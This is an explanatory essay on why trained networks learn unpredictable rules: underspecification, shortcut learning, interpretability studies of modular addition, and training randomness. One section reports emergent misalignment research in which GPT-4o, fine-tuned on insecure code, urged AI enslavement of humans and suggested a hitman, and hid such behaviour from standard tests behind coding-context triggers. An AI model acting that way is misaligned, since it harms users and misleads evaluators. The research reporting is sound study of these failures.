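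Underspecification can be serious even when a model has only two unknown numbers, as in a simulated epidemic that D'Amour and colleagues studied. Early in an epidemic, nearly everyone can still catch the disease, so infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, where β is how fast an infected person passes the disease on and D is how many days that person stays infectious. Early case numbers determine only this rate, and many pairs of β and D produce it. In the three examples below, infections double about every three and a half days.

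| β (per day) | D (days) | Early growth, β − 1/D | Share of people infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 2 | 0.2 | 4.5% |
| 0.3 | 10 | 0.2 | 30% |
| 0.25 | 20 | 0.2 | 48% |

A health minister would want to know which row was true, but she can't work it out from the early data. In the simulation, the pair gradient descent arrived at depended on its starting guess for D, and forecasts of the peak could differ by orders of magnitude. The model was correct, because the same equations had generated the data. Epidemiologists deal with this by using outside knowledge, such as studies of how long patients carry the virus.

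### The tanks and the weather

The best-known story about a network that learned the wrong rule concerns the United States Army. Researchers trained a network on photographs of woods, some with camouflaged tanks and some without. It perfectly sorted both the training photographs and others the researchers had held back. But when the Pentagon took new photographs, the network did no better than chance. Eventually somebody noticed that all the original tank photographs came from cloudy days and all the empty woods from sunny ones, so the network had learned to recognize the weather instead of the tanks.

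The tank story illustrates underspecification well, but it probably never happened. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, by the writer Gwern, collects versions going back to 1992. He and several others looked for a primary source for more than five years and didn't find one. The versions contradict each other about nearly everything. One man remembered hearing the story told about pigeons in 1984. In other versions the tanks are American, Soviet or made of plywood, the date ranges from the 1960s to the Gulf War, and sometimes it is the tanks that were photographed on sunny days.

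Gwern's best guess is that the story began with a question from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, Fredkin recalled a talk in Los Angeles, about half a century earlier, on a network that could detect tanks. He had objected that the picture with tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the one without on a cloudy day, so the network had only learned to tell bright from dim. He did not claim that anyone had confirmed this. The talk may have been about a real project at Philco-Ford, whose researchers prepared their images in a way that removed differences in overall brightness. The Army liked the results enough to classify them, so the researchers could not publish anything that might have stopped the rumour.

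A military network may still have made the mistake, but a real failure would probably have left a report, or at least a name.

Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, of the company Aligned AI, later deliberately reproduced the failure in the story. They further trained an existing image model on pictures of tanks on bright days and forests on dark days. The model separated the training pictures perfectly. On new pictures, where tanks and sunshine were less strongly linked, it no longer separated the two groups clearly, and most of the pictures in the half it rated more tank-like had no tanks.

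Gwern had argued that a modern image network was unlikely to fail like this. Engineers often vary the brightness of training pictures, and a network already trained on a huge, varied collection should tend to look for edges and shapes. The Aligned AI model had started with that kind of broad training, so its failure is weak evidence against his argument. But its makers had chosen the worst data they could, and their post gives no accuracy figures, so the experiment shows only that the failure is possible.

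Gwern's list of real cases includes a better teaching example than the tank story. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich wanted a network to recognize 54 classes of insects. His student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one box at a time, and each box held one class. The bubbles in the alcohol looked different from day to day, so they could help identify the class. The network did surprisingly well, but when Dietterich checked which parts of the pictures it depended on, he found that it was using the bubbles and ignoring the insects.

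### A hundred copies of BERT

The tank and insect examples each involve only one network, so they can't show whether the same data might have produced a better one. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested this in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* by training 100 copies of BERT, a language model from Google, to judge whether one sentence implies a second, contradicts it, or does neither. The copies all started from the same pretrained BERT and used the same examples. They differed only in the order of those examples and in the starting weights of a small final layer.

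Every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test, and any two copies gave the same answer to about 93 per cent of the questions. An engineer who saw only these results would reasonably have treated the copies as interchangeable.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on pairs of sentences that share words but differ in meaning. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with subject and object swapped, the worst copy got nothing right and the best got 66.2 per cent. The average was 19 per cent, far below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Most copies had evidently learned something close to a rule that if two sentences use the same words, the first implies the second. That rule works well on the training data, where such pairs usually do match in meaning.

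However, all the copies did badly when the first sentence was passive, as in "the senators were helped by the managers". None scored above 4 per cent at recognising that the senators had not helped the managers. In this case, the shared data and starting point did settle what the copies learned.

Later work has mostly supported these findings. D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with five versions of a larger BERT they had pretrained, training each one 20 times on the same task. The 100 results again varied widely on the harder tests, and the random seeds used in pretraining and in the later phase both mattered. As *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) recounts, other researchers found that the original 100 copies fall into two groups, one that makes some use of grammar and one that treats a sentence roughly as a bag of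 words. The groups lie in separate valleys of the loss, so gradually changing the weights from one group's to the other's would make the predictions worse along the way.

*On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) gives a reason for caution about small differences in scores between copies of a model. It reports training two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognize paraphrases. The smaller model's scores had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, but only about 0.21 points reflected real differences between copies, and the rest came from which examples happened to be in the test. For the larger model, nearly all of the variation reflected real differences. A range from zero to two thirds is much too wide to be explained by chance in the choice of questions.

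### Systems built for use

D'Amour and colleagues, most of them at Google, tested whether this also happened in the kinds of systems that companies and hospitals use. They trained each system several times, usually changing only the random seed, checked that the copies did equally well on the ordinary test, and then gave them a harder one.

Fifty copies of a standard image network scored an average of 75.9 per cent on ordinary photographs, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated photographs, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs barely predicted how well it would do on pixelated ones.

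Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease caused by diabetes agreed closely on photographs from familiar cameras but varied more on photographs from a camera type missing from the training data. In another experiment, 100 language models rated how similar two sentences were. Their ratings matched human ratings about equally well, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But when the sentences mentioned occupations, some models relied on gender much more than others, and the correlation between their ratings and the real share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

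The team also found weaker evidence when it tested ten copies of a network that classifies skin conditions. Accuracy on particular skin types seemed to vary between copies, but for most skin types this could easily have been chance, and the team called the results exploratory.

They distinguished faults that the training data force on every copy of a network from faults that differ between copies. Some networks for diagnosing skin cancer relied on the ink that doctors had drawn around suspicious marks. The ink helped to predict the diagnosis in the training data, so any network that did as well as possible on that data would have used it, and every copy would have had the same fault. When copies fail differently, that is partly good news, because the same process can also produce a better network. In the gender experiment, accurate models did not need to rely on stereotypes. But a developer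 can pick out the better copies only by thinking of the right thing to test for.

These networks were small and their training data narrow, but limited evidence suggests that scale does not remove the problem. D'Amour and colleagues also tested copies of a larger image model that had first trained on 300 million pictures. The copies' performance varied less than that of the smaller network's copies on pixelated photographs, but more on photographs with low contrast. A result from a 2020 image model can't show whether the same is true of today's systems, including language models, whose much broader training may leave fewer questions open.

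### Insecure code and dinner with Nazis

A more recent experiment, which came about by accident, used OpenAI's GPT-4o, a large model in everyday use. Jan Betley, a researcher at the nonprofit Truthful AI, and his colleagues had trained models to write code with security holes for a project on whether models can describe their own behaviour. When the team asked these models whether they were aligned with human values, the models rated themselves much lower than usual, so the team decided to test whether the ratings were accurate.

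*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, first reported in February 2025, in which researchers trained GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each followed by code that contained a security hole and no warning about it. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time, as intended. But it also told users that AI should enslave humans, suggested hiring a hitman to a user who was tired of her husband, and named top Nazis as dinner party guests. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it gave harmful answers 20 per cent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. GPT-4.1, a newer model, gave harmful answers about 50 per cent of the time after the same training.

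None of the 6,000 examples involves a dinner party, so they fit both a model that writes bad code but is otherwise pleasant and a model that is malicious in general. Betley and colleagues varied the training data to see what mattered. Training on the same kind of code without the security holes did not make the model malicious in general. Training on insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a class on security, mostly did not either. The code in that version was equally insecure, so the difference seems to come from what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions.

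Before publishing, the team surveyed researchers who had not heard about the results. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes a description of the survey by Owain Evans, who led the project. The researchers read a long list of possible experimental results, with the real ones mixed in, and judged how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the praise of Hitler and the hostility to humans. The survey was a sensible guard against later claims to have known all along, which several people on Twitter did make. But Evans called it a "little survey", and his accounts give no numbers, so it is better evidence that researchers did not generally expect the result than that nobody could have predicted it. At least one commentator, Colin Fraser, said he had predicted it and was surprised anyway.

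Other teams have since reproduced the effect with different data. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports rates between 27 and 35 per cent after narrow training on medical, financial or sports material. The size of the effect is less certain, because *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that scores can shift substantially when a different judge grades the same answers. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes the effect as more brittle than earlier work implied. A few good examples had seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended mostly on the length of the responses in the data. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly misalign and realign a model.

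*Conditional misalignment* (2026) shows that standard tests can miss harmful behaviour. When researchers mixed the insecure code with examples of good behaviour, the trained models looked fine on the standard questions. But when the conversation began with instructions about coding, the models gave harmful answers, and they did so more often when their training data contained more of the insecure code.

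These experiments concern how a model behaves, not what it is able to do. GPT-4o could presumably have written a speech praising Hitler before the extra training, if induced to. The experiments are therefore evidence for premise 3, that nobody can reliably foresee what a network will learn, but they don't show that a developer has missed an ability.

They also involved training that was bad on purpose. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Evans described a case in which the training was not meant to be bad. Anthropic had trained some models to answer every request, including harmful ones, so that its staff could measure what the models could do without safeguards. These models turned out to have somewhat malicious tendencies of their own. Anthropic had not intended this, and its staff had been using the models without realising they had these tendencies.

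### Simple rules

If training picked at random among the 64 rules that fit the labelled mushrooms, it would correctly classify about half of the unlabelled ones on average, no better than tossing a coin. But the BERT copies, which chose among three answers, correctly classified about 84 per cent of new sentence pairs. Something in the training must therefore favour rules that work on new examples.

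Much of the answer seems to be simplicity bias, the tendency of training to arrive at the simpler of the rules that fit. Ten of the 65,536 mushroom rules are about as simple as a rule can be. Two give every mushroom the same label, and the other eight each depend on a single question, like "red caps are poisonous" or "spotted caps are safe". Any two of these ten disagree about at least eight kinds of mushroom, and only six kinds are unlabelled, so at most one of the ten can fit the expert's labels.

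If the expert had labelled the mushrooms by tossing a coin, each simple rule would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of fitting all ten labels, and the chance that any of them would fit would be about 1 per cent. So when a simple rule fits, the fit is probably not a coincidence. A complicated rule could easily fit by coincidence, because 64 of the 65,536 rules will fit whatever the labels are.

This is a good reason to expect networks to generalize when the correct rule is simple in the way that training favours, but often it isn't. For a network that receives a photograph as a list of brightness values, the average brightness is very simple and the shape of a tank is complicated. People find the tank simpler because they have a word for it and have been recognizing objects all their lives.

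In *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019) describe a woman in a foreign country who hears a word each time she sees a picture of a fire truck. Every picture also has a small blue line in the corner, so even a person could misunderstand the word, which might mean fire truck, horizontal blue line, blue line, or just line. They conjectured that training leads image networks to learn "false structures" of this kind, which match the right answers on the data but are simpler and therefore easier to learn.

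Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network learns a simple rule that works on the data but is not the one people wanted. Shortcut learning and successful learning both result from a preference for simplicity. Developers can't get rid of shortcut learning just by removing that preference, because a network without it would do no better than a coin flip on new data.

### How much this lets anyone predict

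If training always produced the simplest rule that fits the data, and people could tell which rule that was, they could predict from the data what a network would learn. They can do this to some extent. The designers of the test that McCoy and colleagues used had noticed that sentences with the same words usually matched in meaning in the training data. They suspected that networks would rely on this and two similar shortcuts, so they wrote questions on which the shortcuts give wrong answers. The results supported their suspicion. On average, the 100 copies answered 28 per cent of the questions about the shared-words shortcut correctly, and 5 and 13 per cent of those about the other two.

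But they couldn't have known how strongly a particular copy would rely on them, since copies of the same network ranged from 5 to 55 per cent on the first shortcut alone. These results are also evidence against the strongest form of the conjecture by Thesing and colleagues, that training forces a network to learn the false structure. If it did, all the copies should have failed about equally badly.

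It is harder to predict what a large language model will learn, because what is simple for the model depends on what it has already learned. Evans suggested to 80,000 Hours that an assistant who is malicious only about Python code, and otherwise kind and honest, is a strange character who hardly ever appears in what people write, while someone who is generally bad is much more familiar. So for a model trained on much of the internet, becoming generally bad may be the simpler change. He thought weaker models showed the effect less because they may not understand why it is wrong to slip insecure code to a beginner. He also said nobody has a full explanation yet.

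Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found some support for the idea that training strongly favours the broad change. They varied the training process to look for models that fit the narrow data equally well but behaved better in general, and found no strong examples. They also found that a model's internal activity when it read a question, before any narrow training, partly predicted how badly it would answer that question after the training. This signal could become useful for forecasting such effects, but researchers could look for it only because they already knew what they were trying to predict.

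The simplicity explanation of Betley's result came after the result. To predict the result from simplicity, someone would have needed to know how GPT-4o represents good and bad people, and that these representations would matter for a training set about code. Simplicity bias is a sound reason to expect a network to learn something sensible from good data, and it can suggest shortcuts to test for, but it is much less useful for finding shortcuts that nobody has thought of. Correctly predicting the rule a network will learn would still not show how the network carries it out. Researchers who trained a tiny network to add numbers as on a clock face knew the right answer to every sum but were still surprised by its method.

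## What a small network learned about addition, and how long it took to find out

On a clock, six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock. Mathematicians write this as 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12), where "mod 12" means only the remainder after dividing by 12 counts. The same arithmetic, called modular addition, works on a clock with any number of hours.

Addition is about the easiest thing a network can learn, yet researchers have been trying since 2022 to find out how networks do it, and they still disagree about parts of the answer.

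### Success after a long failure

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models, on half of the table for division mod 97. They gave it each number as an arbitrary symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. In under 1,000 steps of training, the network got nearly every training example right, but it still did no better than chance on the other half of the table, which it had never seen. Its accuracy there barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and it took close to a million to become nearly perfect.

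The team, then at OpenAI, called this grokking, after a science-fiction word for understanding something completely. A developer who stopped the run at 50,000 steps would have concluded from the test scores that the network could only memorise.

Networks don't always grok. When Power and colleagues used more training data, the two scores tended to rise together. For one formula, *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* (mod 97), the network never got beyond memorising in the time they allowed, even when trained on 95 per cent of the table. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) linked the delay to the overall size of a network's weights. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from arithmetic.

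### Adding angles

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gave the first detailed account of what such a network learns. The team trained a one-layer transformer with just over 200,000 weights to add numbers mod 113. Trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, the network memorised them quickly and began to get the others right after about 10,000 steps. The team then reverse-engineered the trained network.

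They found that the network had placed the numbers around a circle and was adding angles. On an ordinary clock, 8 is 240 degrees round from the top and 6 is 180 degrees. Together they make 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60 degrees, which is two o'clock.

The network doesn't store the angles themselves. It stores the two coordinates of each point, which are the cosine and sine of its angle, and combines them using identities from school trigonometry:

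cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*

It then scores every possible answer *c*. For 8 + 6 on a twelve-hour clock, the score is cos(2π(8 + 6 − *c*)/12). At *c* = 2 the angle is one full turn, so the score is 1, the highest a cosine can be. The answers 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, opposite 2 on the clock, scores −1.

With 113 numbers on the circle, the neighbours of the right answer would score 0.998, and a small error anywhere in the network could make one of them score highest. The network avoided this by using five circles at once. Consecutive numbers were 14 places apart on the first circle, and 35, 41, 42 and 52 places apart on the others. These step sizes are called frequencies. Numbers that are close together on one circle are usually far apart on another. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score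 5 and the next number about −2.

A circuit is a part of a trained network that carries out one identifiable computation. Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that they had found the circuit this network used for addition. Of the 512 neurons in the network's main layer, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency. When the team removed everything from the network's output except the five frequencies, its loss fell by 70 per cent, so the rest had been making its predictions worse. When they instead blocked the directions in which the neurons carried those frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, higher than the loss from giving all 113 answers equal probability (ln 113, or about 4.7).

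Once the researchers understood the circuit, they could go back and trace how it formed. For the first 1,400 steps, the network memorised answers. Between steps 1,400 and 9,400 it built the angle-adding circuit, but its results on new pairs hardly changed. Those results jumped only afterwards, as weight decay, a part of the training program that keeps shrinking all the weights, removed the memorised answers. The circuit remained because it could do the same job with smaller weights. Anyone who tested the network on new pairs at step 9,000 would have seen almost no sign of the ability, even though it was largely in place.

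This is encouraging for people who hope to predict abilities by looking inside networks. However, the team needed to know the five frequencies to make these measurements, which they had learned from the finished network. They also wrote that they had no general way to predict when the jump would happen.

### The Pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) named this method the Clock and reported an alternative to it. They trained transformers to add mod 59. A transformer's attention combines information from different positions in the input, with strengths that depend on the input. In the Clock account, attention does the multiplication that the trigonometric identities require. The researchers fixed the attention in some networks so that it always mixed the two numbers in the same way, and those networks still learned to add.

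According to Zhong and colleagues, the networks did this by averaging the two points rather than adding their angles. On a clock face with radius 1, the point midway between 8 and 6 is in the direction of 7, cos 30° ≈ 0.87 from the centre. For every pair of numbers that adds up to 2 on the clock, as 8 and 6 do, the midpoint is on the straight line from 7 through the centre to 1. The network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. There is one line for each answer, and together the lines cut the clock face into slices, like a pizza.

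The Pizza's score for an answer is the Clock's score multiplied by the midpoint's distance from the centre. The table shows both methods' scores for the right answer, 2.

| Pair | Direction of the midpoint | Pizza score for 2 | Clock score for 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 7 | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 + 6 | 7 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 9 + 5 | 7 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 10 + 4 | none | 0 | 1.00 |
| 11 + 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
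| 12 + 2 | 1 | 0.87 | 1.00 |

The numbers 10 and 4 are six apart, so they are on opposite sides of the clock and their midpoint is the centre. Every answer then scores zero, so the network's scores don't identify the correct one.

A network can get round this by using several frequencies. On a 59-hour clock, 0 and 29 are almost opposite, and their midpoint is only 0.03 from the centre. On a circle where each number moves two places, 29 lands on 58, right next to 0, and the midpoint is almost on the rim. When Zhong and colleagues left one of their Pizza networks with a single circle, it got 32.8 per cent of sums right, and with three it got 91.4 per cent. (Twelve is an awkward number for this trick. Any circle that doesn't put 10 and 4 opposite each other puts them in the same place, and then it can't tell 2 from 8.)

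The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores on each of that network's main circles, and the Clock formula explained about 75 per cent. When the researchers gradually moved from fixed to ordinary attention, the networks switched from Pizza to Clock fairly abruptly. Some seemed to use both formulas, and many used neither. By a strict standard, 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that learned the task perfectly had arranged the numbers in neat circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers had. Others had arranged them in lines or looping curves, which the researchers left for later study.

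### Shuffling five cards

A second dispute began over a slightly harder task. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. Given two shuffles, the network has to output that single shuffle. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) mainly studied a network with one hidden layer and no attention. They argued that it turns each shuffle into a matrix, a grid of numbers, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. The Clock is a special case of this, because a rotation can also be written as a matrix.

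Mathematicians can list all the basic families of matrices that work for a given task. Chughtai and colleagues found that networks consistently used families from this list, but which ones each network learned, and in what order, was arbitrary. Two families accounted for 85 per cent of the variation in their main network's scores.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same network and task but concluded that the neurons sort the shuffles into sets called cosets, and that the network doesn't multiply matrices. One such set is all the shuffles that put card 5 in first place. In their account, each neuron becomes active only when the combined shuffle is definitely outside a certain set. The answers to 25 questions of the form "is this card in that position?" are enough to identify any shuffle. Working out why the two teams had disagreed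 took extensive effort. Stander, Yu and colleagues wrote that even here it is "incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions".

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) describes structure that both teams had missed. The network had learned a small set of points, and the matrices in the first account swap these points around. This partly explains why one team saw matrices and the other saw sorting.

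They also had a better way of checking an explanation, which was to use the explanation to write a program that reads a network's weights and proves that the network's accuracy is at least some figure. If the explanation is incomplete, the guaranteed figure comes out low. Their own explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. They couldn't get a useful guarantee from either of the earlier explanations, although both teams had supported theirs with careful experiments.

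### One method or several

Some of the same questions came up again for addition when McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, that all the networks follow one general scheme. They compared it to the Chinese remainder theorem, an old result about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, several numbers below 91 leave remainder 3 when divided by 7, and several leave remainder 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both. The networks use less exact information than remainders. Each circle picks out a group of numbers that includes the answer, and the answer is the number that is in all the groups.

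In this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same plan, just as two programs can use the same search method but store their data differently. This description is reasonable, but it doesn't show that Zhong and colleagues were wrong, because they were asking how the networks carried out the plan.

In December 2025, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues published *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had released, and trained hundreds more. In both kinds, the neurons responded most strongly when the two numbers were equal, which had been thought to be a sign of a Pizza network. They concluded that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

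This seems too strong. They did not re-examine the network from Nanda and colleagues, which added mod 113. They also report in their appendices that in networks with ordinary attention, a few neurons respond to the combined angle, as the Clock requires. One of the measures Zhong and colleagues used to tell the two methods apart also still differed greatly on average between the two kinds of network, though it couldn't classify every network. Networks with ordinary attention may mostly use the Pizza, with some of the Clock mixed in.

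In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons the method uses. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 256 neurons to add mod 31, and varied the learning rule, the procedure that works out each neuron's share of the error and adjusts the weights accordingly. With a standard rule, the first hidden layer's computation used the equivalent of about 154 equally important neurons. When they evened out the size of the error signal that each neuron received, the figure rose to about 254. The networks still added angles, and their accuracy on new pairs fell only from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent.

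The concentrated networks learned subtraction in 640 rounds of further training, compared with 1,540 for the spread-out ones, largely because they had idle neurons to use. A network starting from scratch took 1,410. So two networks can add by the same method, with nearly the same score, and still differ a lot in how quickly they learn something else.

The studies looked at quite different networks, which explains some of the disagreement.

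| Study | Main task | Networks | Method reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanda and colleagues | Addition mod 113 | One-layer transformer, ordinary attention | Clock |
| Zhong and colleagues | Addition mod 59 | Transformers with one to four layers, fixed to ordinary attention | Clock, Pizza and others |
| Chughtai and colleagues | Shuffles of five cards | One hidden layer, no attention | Multiplying matrices |
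| Stander and colleagues | Shuffles of five or six cards | One hidden layer, no attention | Sorting into cosets |
| Wu and colleagues | Shuffles of five cards | One hidden layer, no attention | Elements of both |
| McCracken and colleagues | Addition on clocks of many sizes | One to four layers, with and without attention | One general scheme |
| Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues | Addition mod 59 | One to three layers, with and without attention | Mostly Pizza |
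| Sager and colleagues | Addition mod 31 | Two hidden layers, no attention | Adding angles, not Pizza |

The last two rows probably don't contradict each other. Sager and colleagues fed the two numbers into their networks side by side, and the networks that Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained that way were the ones that didn't use the Pizza. The number of frequencies also depends on the design. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes simple networks whose neurons together cover all the frequencies, which would be 56 on a 113-hour clock. McCracken and colleagues found that networks use far fewer if they have another layer or can learn their own way of representing the numbers.

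The argument about shuffles was a real disagreement, since both teams studied the same kind of network on the same task. The argument about whether ordinary attention leads to the Clock is also a real disagreement.

### What the experts can now predict

These networks are tiny and their task is fully understood, yet experts published conflicting accounts of them for years. If a company says it has worked out how part of a large model operates, it is sensible to ask how the company checked.

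The tools used to study a network can mislead experts. Networks also learn to multiply modulo a prime number, but their weights seemed to use every frequency at once, so researchers suspected a messier method than the one for addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that the weights looked messy because researchers had searched for patterns with a mathematical tool suited to addition. A tool suited to multiplication showed that the networks were converting multiplication into addition.

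Mod 13, for example, every number from 1 to 12 is a power of 2. Since 9 is 2⁸ and 12 is 2⁶, multiplying 9 by 12 means adding 8 and 6 on a twelve-hour clock. That gives 2, so the answer is 2², or 4. The ordinary product, 108, also leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 13. Power and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that the two tasks are equivalent for a network that sees only arbitrary symbols, but it still took years for someone to find the right way to examine the network.

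But the same research now allows some predictions. Researchers keep finding circles, even in *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026), where an image-generating network adds numbers shown as pictures. McCracken and colleagues predicted that the number of frequencies should grow only with the logarithm of the clock's size. By their formula, four random frequencies on a 113-hour clock give at least an even chance that the right answer will beat all others by a tenth of the maximum score. A clock ten times as large requires six. The networks they trained on clocks of very different sizes followed this pattern closely.

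In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) returned to the five cards and made the most impressive predictions. A network can represent the 120 shuffles using 120 independent dimensions. From the table of right answers alone, they calculated which 16 dimensions a network should end up relying on. There were two equally good sets of 16, and all twenty of their ordinary networks moved towards the same one. When they restricted networks to the right dimensions from the start, the typical time to grok fell from 64,050 steps to 150.

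They also confined networks to dimensions that can't distinguish all the shuffles, and calculated the highest score those networks could reach. In one case it was 149 of the 8,640 test pairs. They trained ten networks with different random seeds, and all ten got exactly 149.

Premise 3, that nobody can reliably foresee what a network will learn, is therefore false for some networks. But Jeong and colleagues needed the complete table of right answers, and their method is undefined for tasks without this kind of algebraic structure. They could predict the typical delay quite well, but individual networks took from 27,600 to 160,500 steps. The researchers also don't know why one set of dimensions always won.

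### How far this reaches in large models

Researchers have also begun to find out how large language models add. In March 2025, Anthropic described how one of its models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. One part of the model estimates the size of the answer while another computes its last digit, 5, and together they give 95.

*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes more recent work by Feucht and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. They found that the model uses the same circuit for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. It works out the month with its machinery for decimal addition, whereas someone who had studied only the small networks might have expected a circle with twelve places for the months.

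These are real achievements, but they cover very little of what such models do. Anthropic's researchers said in 2025 that their method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for a prompt of a few dozen words, a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits. Llama-3.1-8B is also much smaller than the leading models of 2026.

Researchers also cannot judge what a model can do from how much of it seems to be in use. Sager and colleagues trained a language model with 30 million weights and found that 24 per cent of the units they examined were nearly unused. When they changed how weight decay applied to each unit, that share fell to 1.3 per cent, but the model's loss on new text was only slightly lower.

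Looking inside a model can still reveal things about its abilities that tests alone would not. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* argues that a general addition circuit is a reason to expect Llama to handle sums that nobody has tried, as long as the model keeps using that circuit and the circuit controls its answers. That seems right, so a few tests can support a broader conclusion than they could alone. But someone still has to run the model on new kinds of question to check that it uses the circuit for them.

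Anthropic's team thought that Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote rhyming verse one word at a time, and was surprised to find that it often picked the rhyme in advance and then wrote a line to reach it. The team had already seen the model write verse, so the surprise was about what it could do internally.

Wu and colleagues come closest to establishing an ability without a test. Their program proves how accurate a network is without trying every pair of inputs, but it was only three times as fast as trying all 14,400 pairs. It also needed a precise definition of the right answer, which nobody has for most of what language models do.

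Finding an ability that nobody has thought to look for is even harder. The researchers who studied these small networks knew from the start which task each one had learned, so they knew what kind of pattern to search for. Even so, some of them examined a network that could multiply perfectly and mistakenly thought its method was disorganized.

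## How much chance decides in training

The networks that learned to combine shuffles of five cards took widely varying amounts of time to do so, although they all had the same design and task. The outcome of a training run can be hard to predict for two reasons, either of which can occur without the other. Many solutions may fit the data, as with the mushrooms, and tiny differences may decide which solution a run reaches.

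Suppose a program must find two weights, *u* and *v*, that add up to 10, and its loss is (*u* + *v* − 10)². Infinitely many pairs work, but gradient descent changes both weights by the same amount at every step, so a small change in the starting weights makes a small change in the final ones. A run that starts at 0 and 0 ends at 5 and 5, and one that starts at 0.001 and 0 ends at 5.0005 and 4.9995.

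Suppose a network has a single weight *w* and multiplies its input by *w*². If the correct output equals the input, the loss for an input of 1 is (*w*² − 1)², which is zero only at *w* = 1 and *w* = −1. A run that starts at 0.001 ends at 1, and one that starts at −0.001 ends at −1. With a step size of 0.05, the gap between the two runs grows from 0.002 to almost exactly 2 within about 50 steps.

A system has sensitive dependence on starting conditions when an arbitrarily small change at the start can make a large difference later. The chaotic rule 4*x*(1 − *x*) has it everywhere. The one-weight network has it only at zero, so a small nudge to a run that starts at 0.5 doesn't change where it ends. The network also computes the same thing at both solutions, 1 and −1, because they have the same square. So a tiny change at the start of a training run can greatly change the final weights without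 changing what the network can do.

### A change of one bit

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a 14-layer network to sort small photographs into ten classes. Several things vary by chance during training, including the starting weights, the order of the photographs, the random flips and crops applied to them, and tiny differences in arithmetic that arise because the graphics processor's software gives up exact repeatability for speed. The researchers varied one of these at a time and trained 100 networks for each. Whichever one they varied, two networks typically gave different answers for 10.5 to 10.7 per cent of the test photographs. Varying everything at once didn't increase the disagreement.

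They then changed only one weight in the first layer, by the smallest amount the computer could store, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. In one such run, the altered network's accuracy differed from the original's by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the data, 2.33 after two and 10.42 after three. By the end of training, both networks were right about 90 per cent of the time. But when the researchers trained 100 networks, each with one such change, any two of them disagreed on about 10.6 per cent of the photographs, almost as many as if they had started from completely different weights.

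Every source of chance had the same effect because each changes at least one weight slightly, and training magnifies that change to the same final level.

The effect of the one-bit change depends on the model and the task. In models with no hidden layer, the change didn't alter any test answers, but one hidden layer was enough to restore the effect. On handwritten digits, which the networks recognised 99 per cent of the time, the change produced only about half as much disagreement as all the sources of chance together. In a small language model, it produced as much as all of them together.

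### How quickly a nudge stops mattering

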